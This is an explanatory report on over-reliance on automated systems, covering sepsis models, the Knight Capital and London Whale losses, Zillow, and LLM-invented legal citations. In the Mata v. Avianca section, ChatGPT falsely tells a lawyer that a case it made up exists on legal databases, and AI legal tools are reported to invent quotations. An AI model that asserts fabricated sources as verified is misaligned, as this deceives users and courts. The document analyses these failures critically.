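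Suppose the model flags 100 patients with failing organs, of whom 20 have an infection. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics for those 20 and, because of the alerts, for 20 who aren't infected. The records now contain 40 apparent cases, so the model seems right 40% of the time instead of 20%. A new model trained on those records would learn to flag more patients like the uninfected 20.

If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert looks false. A model retrained on enough such cases might give similar patients lower scores, even though the earlier patients avoided sepsis only because someone acted on the alert.

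Wong and colleagues acknowledge that changes in doctors' behaviour may have made the model look more accurate in their study. They think the effect was probably limited, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. However, the old alerts could have affected the earlier records in the same way, which weakens the second reason. A hospital could reduce the effect by running a new model without showing its scores to staff, although the researchers say this was not feasible at their sites because staff relied on the alerts for care. It could also have doctors who have not seen the scores review a sample of records.

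### What incident reports miss

In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, Wachter cites a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors, 6% of which were attributed to technology. He thinks the true share is higher, because the people filing reports have to decide what counts as technology-related. If a doctor ignores an important alert after seeing 57 others that day, the person filing the report may blame the doctor. If a nurse can't easily ask a doctor about an order because the doctor is now typing two floors away, the person filing the report is unlikely to mention the computer. In the London case, the health service's representative also attributed the false record to human error.

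Hospital software can count how often staff dismiss alerts, but the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that these counts do not always show why staff dismissed them or what happened to the patient. A high count could mean that staff are careless or that most alerts are useless. At UCSF, the software would have recorded two dismissed alerts in the same way as any others.

Errors are also reported only if somebody notices them. The London man knew he did not have diabetes, but a patient who already has several illnesses might accept another diagnosis. An elderly or less literate patient might never find the mistake. If staff overlook sepsis because no alert appeared, the record may show only a late diagnosis.

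Even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate without a count of the occasions on which errors could have happened. A practice that handles 175 documents a day would process about 44,000 in 250 working days. If one document in 10,000 led to a false record, the practice would have four or five false records a year. The same number at a practice that processed 4,400 documents a year would mean a rate ten times as high. Nobody can calculate such a rate for Annie from a single news report, or for barcode systems from a single overdose.

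A rise in reports may also reflect better detection. Wachter told Lean Blog that newer estimates of medical harm may look worse partly for this reason. He has studied medicine with and without computers, and he believes that they have made care safer overall, despite the overdose at his own hospital. He told The World that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records and barcodes.

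## How did trading programs and risk models multiply financial losses?

Trading programs have multiplied losses by acting faster than people could stop them, and risk models have done so by making large positions look safe enough to approve. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. Its staff saw trouble almost at once but could not find the cause in time. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion that year on trades that a faulty model had made look about half as risky. Its managers had weeks to respond, and several other measures indicated the danger.

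### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The fullest account of SMARS's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm.

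The trouble started with Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg also split up orders, and it counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS. It left Power Peg on the servers and did not test whether the old code still worked. Without the count, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on again.

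In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, so the flag still activated Power Peg on that server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

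At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff automatic emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven of the eight servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending out new orders for each one, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning.

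Knight's own orders moved the market. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Heavy buying tends to push a price up and heavy selling tends to push it down, so Knight probably got worse prices the longer it kept trading. Other investors also traded at distorted prices, which helped some and hurt others.

### Why nothing stopped the orders

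Knight had several controls, but none could halt SMARS automatically.

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders | They examined orders before SMARS received them, and those orders were fine |
| Cap on prices | It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these had |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares | Nothing connected the limit to the sending of orders |
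| Screen showing the firm's positions | It raised no alerts and did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic emails | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

A person watching a screen could not have enforced the $2 million limit. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or roughly $148 million a minute. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

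Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but the account also held shares from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Knight's technology team searched for the fault while SMARS went on trading. The team removed the new code from the seven working servers. Suspecting that code was natural because it was the most recent change, but removing it left Power Peg on all eight servers and made the problem worse.

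The pilots of Air France 447 similarly made their aircraft's condition harder to understand by trying to control it. Unlike a pilot, Knight could disconnect its program from the market and look for the fault afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure to guide staff in a serious incident, and that staff needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Over-trust or poor engineering?

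The case that individual Knight employees over-trusted SMARS is weak. Those who received the 97 emails had almost an hour and a half to act on evidence of a problem, but Knight had not taught them to treat such messages as warnings, and an ordinary employee probably would not have read them closely. No one kept trusting SMARS once the unwanted positions appeared.

The case against the firm is stronger. Since July 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance department organised a review, and the reviewers listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight met the rule. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

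Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend disaster rehearsal after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. It also had the means to prevent such losses, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when losses passed a limit.

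Knight trusted its order router, SMARS, too much, but poor engineering explains more of the loss. Without an automatic stop, even managers who were deeply suspicious of SMARS would have lost a great deal of money while they looked for the fault. If Knight had required someone to compare the eight servers before the launch, it would probably have lost nothing, even if its managers had trusted SMARS completely.

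The SEC makes the same point about a second check. Although earlier cases give reason to be sceptical of adding checkers, this check would have been cheap. It would also have been unusually independent, because a second technician could have looked at the servers without relying on the first technician's word. The criticism relies little on hindsight, since the rule on controls had been in force for a year before the accident.

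Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already left the firm short of capital. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with a competitor, GETCO.

### When programs react to one another

Prices can also fall suddenly when many programs each work as designed, whereas Knight's orders came from one fault at one firm. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell to almost 1,000 points below its previous close, then recovered much of the loss within minutes.

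US regulators blamed the severity of the fall partly on an investment fund's program that was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts tied to the future level of share prices. The program set its pace of selling by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

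The exchange that ran the futures market disputed the fund's role. In 2015 American prosecutors also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, but how much those orders contributed remains disputed. The crash is good evidence that automated strategies can amplify one another, but weaker evidence that anybody trusted a particular program too much.

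On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House that had injured President Obama. American share prices fell by about 1% within a few minutes, taking roughly $136 billion off the value of the S&P 500 companies. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House said the report was false.

Some trading firms used programs that scanned the news for such words, while other traders read the tweet themselves. Nobody outside those firms can say exactly how much of the selling each group did. A person could have checked in perhaps a minute whether any other news organisation was reporting explosions in central Washington, but if the report had been true, the traders who checked would have sold at much worse prices than those who did not.

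Each trader therefore had a reason to act first. Once prices began to fall, the fall looked like confirmation of the news, and a program that followed prices could sell without processing the tweet. Thousands of sales might look like separate judgements about the news when they all came from one false message. Unlike the Post Office, which made a similar mistake about Horizon, the market corrected itself in minutes because the truth was easy to establish.

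### The London Whale

JPMorgan's loss developed much more slowly. The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. One side pays regular premiums, and the other pays out if the company defaults. Rivals noticed how large the trades were, and the press called the trader behind them the "London Whale".

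JPMorgan had a task force of its own managers investigate the loss. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also held an inquiry, which drew on the bank's emails, recorded telephone calls and task-force findings. Its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), describes how the traders came to take so much risk.

Value at risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary market conditions. At the 95% level, a VaR of $100 million means that the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on only about one trading day in 20. It does not estimate how large the loss on that day could be. JPMorgan limited VaR to $95 million for its Chief Investment Office and $125 million for the whole bank.

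| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | The Chief Investment Office exceeds its limit and pushes the whole bank over its own |
| 23 January | Chief executive Jamie Dimon and chief risk officer John Hogan temporarily raise the bank's limit to $140 million |
| 30 January | The bank approves a new VaR model and applies it from 27 January |
| Early March | A different model shows that the traders' portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year |
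| 23 March | The head of the Chief Investment Office, Ina Drew, orders the trading to stop |
| May | The bank discloses large losses and goes back to the old VaR model |

On 27 January, the office's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one, for the same holdings.

### A sum in place of an average

The new model ran on spreadsheets. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's finding that somebody had to complete them "by a process of copying and pasting data" from one to the next. Patrick Hagan, who designed the model, told the Senate that this often took him hours a day and that the bank never gave him enough money to automate it.

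One formula in these spreadsheets was wrong. Hagan intended it to take the change between an old rate and a new one and divide this by their average. As the New Statesman's *Is Excel the most dangerous piece of software in the world?* reports, quoting the task force, the spreadsheet divided by their sum. Suppose that a rate rises from 4 to 6:

- What Hagan intended: (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4
- What the spreadsheet calculated: (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2

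The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum instead of the average halved every calculated change. Volatility measures how widely these changes vary, so it was halved too. The task force thought the mistake had probably had this effect and had lowered the VaR.

The formula may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, because the gap between the two models did not stay at a factor of two. On 6 April the old model would have given $192 million and the new one gave $68 million, a difference of nearly three times. Under the old model, risk had risen by 45% since late January, while under the new one it had hardly changed.

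Other factors must have contributed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations lists further errors in the calculation and a component that the bank's reviewers had never tested or approved. Hagan had also designed the model to produce lower figures than the old one, which he considered too cautious. The spreadsheet formula became the best known of these faults, perhaps because it is the easiest to describe.

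The New Statesman fairly points out that spreadsheets let people build the calculations they need without waiting for a software department. But an ordinary spreadsheet leaves little record of who changed what, which is a problem when the calculation controls billions of dollars.

### How a lower number allowed more trading

A VaR limit restrains traders only through the model that calculates the VaR. The figures for 27 January show how much depended on the choice of model, if one assumes that measured risk rises in proportion to the size of the portfolio:

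| Model and limit | Measured risk | What the office had to do or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, $95 million limit | $132 million | Cut its holdings by 28% |
| New model, $95 million limit | $66 million | Add 44% |
| New model, $70 million limit | $66 million | Add 6% |

The bank considered the proposal in the last row but did not adopt it. With a limit of $70 million, the new model would have ended the breach but left the traders very little room to expand. Drew later told the Senate that "everything can't happen at once" and that models change all the time. The bank was reviewing all of the office's limits at the time and kept the old VaR limit in place during the review.

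The traders used the extra room under their VaR limit to enlarge the portfolio. Its net face value grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to more than $157 billion three months later. The traders called the position "huge", although face value is not a measure of risk, since some contracts offset others. The office never exceeded its VaR limit again while it used the new model.

In this cascade, the spreadsheets produced a wrong number, the bank accepted it, and the system for monitoring limits gave no warning. A manager who received only that system's report had no sign of trouble. The office's VaR also fed into the bank-wide figure that the bank published. InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR* reports that JPMorgan first gave the office's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million and then revised it to $129 million.

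### Who wanted the number to fall?

The Chief Investment Office had two reasons to want a lower VaR figure. The first was the breach. On 20 January the office's risk managers were already presenting the new model as the main remedy, and one told Hogan it would cut the VaR of the traders' portfolio by 44%. Three days later, the head of the trading operation told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in the department that had to approve the model.

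The second reason was capital requirements. Regulators require banks to keep a cushion of their own money, and a larger cushion for a riskier portfolio. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* points out that regulators set these requirements using figures from the banks' own VaR models, which can give a bank a strong incentive to produce low figures. In December 2011 JPMorgan's traders had planned to reduce their risk-weighted assets, the total on which the requirement depends, by $13 billion. They expected $7 billion of this to come from changing models and only $2 billion from cutting the holdings.

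The breach explains the rush in January better than the wish to save capital does, because the new VaR model accounted for just $0.5 billion of that plan. The breach would have forced the traders either to reduce their positions, probably at a loss, or to keep asking for higher limits.

JPMorgan denied that it had changed the model to let the traders take more risk. Some of the people involved sincerely believed that the old model exaggerated the danger. If it did, a better model should have produced lower figures, so the fall in measured risk does not by itself disprove the bank's denial. The way the bank approved the model is more damaging. Banks normally run a new model beside the old one for several months and investigate any differences. Here the reviewers tested it only briefly, identified problems that needed fixing and let the office use it before anybody had fixed them, which nobody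 ever did. Hagan said "wow" when Senate staff told him that the risk figure had fallen by half on the first day.

The review was also less independent than it looked. Hagan, who designed and ran the model, worked for the traders whose risk he was measuring. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the trading side had rushed the reviewers and made them more willing to overlook flaws. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, received copies of emails about the change but asked no questions at the time. It later called the bank's management of its VaR models "unsafe and unsound".

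### Did the managers trust the model too much?

By the test used for the other cases, they did. They had contrary evidence and weeks to consider it, and an ordinary risk manager would have wanted to know why the same holdings had become half as risky overnight. Dimon told the Senate that he could normally approve a higher limit in "seconds" on the advice of his risk staff. CFO quotes the task force's conclusion that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

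But the managers rejected other models whose results were unfavorable, so this was not simply a tendency to believe computers. One of these models estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a year of severe stress. Its estimate rose from about $2 billion in early January to $3.2 billion two weeks later. Technical problems then stopped the calculations for five weeks, and the next estimate was $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer called this "very difficult for us to imagine" and told the head of trading that the numbers looked like "garbage".

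The actual loss was at least $6.2 billion. The two figures may be close partly by luck, and a single outcome cannot show that a model of rare events is accurate. The warning still deserved an investigation, but the officer first asked the traders for reassurance. From 6 January, the traders also exceeded a limit on their exposure to changes in the price of credit protection, and by mid-April they were more than 1,000% over it. The bank left them over the limit for months and then replaced the measure.

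JPMorgan's staff trusted models selectively. They accepted the one that let them continue and, instead of taking these warnings seriously, looked for faults in the models that produced them. Automation bias better describes the more distant managers, who saw a report with no breach in it and asked no further questions.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the traders had also overstated the value of their contracts to conceal losses. That part of the failure was due to concealment, as in the Horizon case, rather than over-trust.

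The model's share of the $6.2 billion loss is uncertain. The regulator's specialist told the Senate that without the hurried approval of the model, the traders would have had to reduce their risk in January. The Senate investigators concluded that enforcing the original limit would have restricted the losses and might have prevented them. Blaming the model's approval is plausible, but it assumes that JPMorgan would otherwise have enforced the limit. The bank had just raised that limit and was letting the same traders ignore another, so it might not have held them to this one even without the new model.

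A different limit, on credit risk, did eventually work. According to Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, Drew stopped the trading the day after the traders exceeded it. By then the bank had built much of the portfolio, and selling such large positions quickly would have moved prices against it.

JPMorgan's own assessment was harsher on its Chief Investment Office than on its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) called the office's judgement and execution "poor". The task force's final report, in January 2013, described its views on Dimon as consistent with his own. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, suspected that this was flattery. The task force worked for the man it was judging, so its findings on him deserve some caution. Its account of the spreadsheets is more reliable, because that account embarrassed the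 bank and the Senate's interviews with Hagan support much of it.

### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, used price forecasts both to estimate what homes were worth for other people and to buy homes itself. Its Zillow Offers business bought, repaired and resold them. In November 2021 the company told shareholders that it would close the business and write down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It had bought 9,680 homes in the previous three months and sold 3,032. The division that included the business lost $881 million in 2021.

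Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Everyone who traded houses in 2021 had the same problem, but most bought fewer than Zillow, which bought nearly 10,000 in one quarter. A share trader finds out within seconds what a share will fetch, but a company that renovates houses before selling them may wait months. Zillow could therefore repeat the same error thousands of times before it sold the houses and discovered the mistake.

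A home-buying company can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. Owners who know their homes will tend to accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. If all of them did, the company would overpay by 5% on every house it bought, even though its average error was zero. Zillow's accounts do not separate this effect from the change in the market, so it is unclear how much the effect contributed.

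Zillow is a weaker case of over-trust than JPMorgan. A bad forecast in an unusual market is an ordinary business risk, and the company stopped buying within months. Its mistake was expanding purchases so fast with little evidence of how its recent forecasts were turning out.

### What if many firms use the same AI?

JPMorgan and Zillow each relied on their own models, so their errors stayed largely separate from those of their competitors. Financial authorities worry about many firms using the same models. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of common AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike. It also noted that many firms depend on a few suppliers. The Bank of England gave a similar warning in April 2025.

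Similar models can lead to larger losses even if they are no less accurate. Suppose ten funds each sell $1 billion of shares whenever their model signals danger, and each model gives a false signal on one day in ten. If the errors are independent, the funds mistakenly sell about $1 billion of shares on an average day. If all ten funds use the same model, they make no mistaken sales on nine days out of ten and sell $10 billion on the other. The total is the same over time, but the single large sale is much more likely to push prices down and set off other programs.

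These warnings are forecasts, and the ten funds are hypothetical. The flash crash shows that automated strategies can reinforce one another, but it happened long before LLMs and does not show how firms sharing an AI supplier would behave. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. Measuring how much firms depend on the same models is hard without a full list of which firms use which model.

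Experiments suggest that LLMs may not always make markets more prone to herding. In 2025, Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic studies of herd behaviour with LLMs in place of human traders. The models followed the crowd less than people had and relied more on private information. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, the models could be led to follow others when that was the best strategy.

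This was a laboratory game in which each model received its own piece of information. If copies of one model received the same news, they might all reach the same conclusion without following one another, as the traders who read the false tweet did.

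## How do invented citations get into legal filings?

Invented citations get into legal filings when somebody asks an LLM for cases that support an argument and nobody looks the cases up before filing. Lawyers usually have days to check, unlike the traders who read the false tweet about the White House and had seconds. Free websites can show within a minute or so whether a case exists. Some lawyers skip the check because a complete legal citation looks as if somebody has already checked it.

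### How an LLM invents a case

American case citations have a fixed form: the parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. An LLM trained on thousands of citations can easily reproduce this form by adding one likely word after another. For a famous case, the likely numbers are usually right because they appear so often in the training text. For an obscure point of law, the model can still produce a complete citation, but unless it is connected to a legal database, nothing checks whether the case exists.

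In a 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel of a federal court in New York examined several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real appeal judges, one of whom sat on a different court. Its docket number and page reference belonged to two unrelated cases.

Some of the invented material seems to combine pieces of real citations. *Varghese* cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, but a real case of that name is in volume 516 of the series for Supreme Court decisions. *Varghese* also gives the right volume number but the wrong series for a bankruptcy case, *In re BDC 56*. A system that continues familiar sequences could easily make this mistake, while a database search would have returned the whole citation.

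*Varghese* contains three kinds of error, which take different amounts of work to find:

| Error | Example in *Varghese* | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital*, which does not exist | Look up the citation |
| False quotation | Words attributed to a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain them | Search the decision for the words |
| Real case that does not support the claim | A decision on lawyers' misconduct, cited as if it were about bankruptcy | Read the decision |

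*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds a fourth, a real case that a later court has overturned. Checking for this usually requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision.

Before chatbots, a lawyer was very unlikely to invent a whole case by accident, though they might cite the wrong page. A full citation was therefore good evidence that someone had found the decision. It is much weaker evidence now because LLMs can produce the names, numbers and quotations without anyone having found a decision.

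### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

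Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to make the argument, and the answer cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases". These requests presupposed that such cases existed. Avianca's lawyers later told the court that Mata had cited no existing authority for his argument, and there may have been none.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not read any of the cases it cited. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and expected his research to be reliable.

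| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca files the brief |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers tell the court they cannot find most of the cases |
| 11 and 12 April | Castel orders LoDuca to provide copies of nine decisions |
| 25 April | LoDuca files copies or excerpts of eight, without mentioning ChatGPT |
| 4 May | Castel orders LoDuca to explain why the court should not punish him |
| 25 May | Schwartz admits that ChatGPT was the source |
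| 22 June | Castel orders the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 |

At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. Schwartz's first sworn statement suggested that he had asked before relying on the case in court. In his second, he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already strongly suspected the case was fake. Castel counted these shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

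No matter when he asked, the question was a poor check because the same system produced both the citation and the answer. Searching either database named in the answer would have been an independent check.

Schwartz had already made a better check by looking for the full text of *Varghese*, which he admitted he could not find. He told the court he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and that he "just never thought it could be made up". ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, so his ignorance of how it worked is understandable. But a lawyer did not need to understand chatbots to know not to cite a decision he couldn't find. Schwartz had time to act on the failed search, as an ordinary lawyer would have.

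LoDuca trusted a colleague rather than a machine, and he signed the statement of 25 April without asking questions. He could have discovered that something was badly wrong by reading the first few paragraphs of the attached copy of *Varghese*. It begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by a passenger whom an airline had refused to let board.

### Lacey v. State Farm

In 2025, false citations passed from one law firm to another before they reached a court. Jackie Lacey was disputing her insurer State Farm's attempt to withhold documents. The federal court for central California had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as a special master to settle such questions. His order (C.D. Cal. 2025) attaches the lawyers' sworn accounts of what happened.

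Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial. He outlined Lacey's brief using Google's Gemini and two tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research tool. On 9 April he emailed the outline to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them that he had used AI.

K&L Gates had blocked its lawyers from using such AI tools without training, but this did not stop AI output that arrived in an email from a trusted colleague. Ryan Keech, a partner there, said he had not doubted the citations because he had long respected Copeland and his firm. Keech presumed that somebody would check them before filing, and Copeland assumed that somebody had. Sharing a task also weakened checking in Cymek's experiments.

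About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and looked some of them up to learn more. Otherwise, he might have repeated false citations in an order, as some other judges have done.

Several of the false quotations stated rules that the lawyers later said were correct. One invented case, *Booth v. Allstate*, supposedly held that insurers cannot use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith, and courts in other states had said something similar. Even an expert might therefore not find an invented quotation suspicious.

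On the afternoon of 14 April, Wilner emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not verify. About two hours later, they sent a new version without those two problems but with around half a dozen other AI errors. In their email, they said the two references had been "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI.

Two bad citations should have made the lawyers check the rest. If nine of 27 citations are wrong, someone who checks five at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. On average, however, they will find fewer than two of the nine, so correcting only the errors they find would leave most of them in the brief.

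Wilner struck out the brief, refused to order State Farm to produce the disputed documents, and told the two firms to pay $31,100. He acknowledged that Lacey would suffer from the ruling although she had done nothing wrong. Nobody established which tool had produced the errors. Copeland thought he might have introduced some himself while copying his notes.

### Tools made for lawyers

Companies sell legal research tools that search a database of real cases and give the relevant passages to an LLM, much as CORA did with medical texts. This makes the LLM less likely to invent a case, but it can still misread a real decision or invent quotations from it.

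In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested AI legal tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of answers contained a hallucination, meaning that the answer was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that companies had advertised legal tools as avoiding hallucinations or even being free of them.

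Those percentages apply to earlier versions of the tools. They also come from test questions, so they don't measure how often lawyers' briefs contain invented cases. Hicks describes a newer test by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Hicks gives no rates for these mistakes, so we can't tell from the two tests how much the tools have improved. The newer mistakes seem harder to catch because the cited cases exist.

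The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how such errors can reach an appeal court. Steven Howe was the court-appointed lawyer for John Farris, who was appealing his sentence in a drug trafficking case. A member of Howe's staff uploaded case documents to the AI tool CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges first became suspicious because the file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

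The citations that troubled the judges all referred to real legal sources, but three quotations were false. The brief also misrepresented two earlier decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The other decision addressed a narrow question of how to count participants, which had nothing to do with Farris's appeal.

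A program that only checked whether these sources existed would have found nothing wrong. Howe needed to read the decisions, which a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could do quickly. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, and he said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel. The judges replied that lawyers should understand how a tool can fail before they use it, even if it comes from a trusted supplier. They refused to pay Howe for the appeal and replaced him, which delayed Farris's case.

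Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, object that Howe lost his fee and Farris lost his lawyer in the court case, while no proceeding named Thomson Reuters, which made CoCounsel and had promoted it as reliable. They propose a form of product liability for companies in this position. Their point about unequal consequences is fair, and a lawyer may reasonably trust a specialist product more than a general chatbot. But Howe presented the quotations to a court, and he could have checked them without knowing anything about CoCounsel's design. Lawyers would still need to make that check if suppliers were liable.

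### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known list of these incidents. His database had 2,334 decisions by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It had 1,455 in May. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry may record only a warning.

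Most entries involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve lawyers. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries on 12 October:

| Who used AI | American entries | Share of the 1,492 |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |

The remaining entries involve others, such as expert witnesses. The split has hardly changed in a year. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. About 90% of the 129 law firms and government offices in her sample were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers. These lawyers may have less money for databases and fewer colleagues to check their work. But small firms are also very common, and Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of the cases with their share of all filings.

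Like reports of medical errors, the database can't give an error rate, because it includes only the errors that came to light. Suppose that lawyers file a million AI-assisted briefs in a year and the database records 500 with false citations. If it captures half of the briefs with false citations, there were 1,000, or one in every 1,000 filed. If it captures only 1% of them, there were 50,000, or one in 20. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI or what share of the errors courts detect.

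For the same reason, the split does not show that self-represented people make these errors more often than lawyers. They may file more AI-assisted documents, or their opponents may check their filings more carefully. The database also cannot be used to rank AI tools. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. About half of those name ChatGPT, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT could appear most often only because more lawyers use it.

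Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Better tools are a plausible explanation, but the latest figures will probably rise. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December, so Charlotin has apparently found more than 200 older decisions since then. He may find more from recent months too. If AI tools now make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, courts may also be missing a larger share of the errors.

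### How denial makes the error grow

A false citation that a lawyer withdraws at once usually wastes some of other people's time. It does more harm if the lawyer defends it or removes only the part that somebody has challenged. Castel wrote that the record in *Mata* would have been quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. They waited more than two months, so the court had to search for the cases, issue several orders and hold a hearing.

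Vaquill AI summarises three later orders in which judges considered how lawyers had responded:

| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 | Deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supported | Part of a total of $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Did not fully accept responsibility or answer the court openly | $2,500 |
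| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practising before that court |

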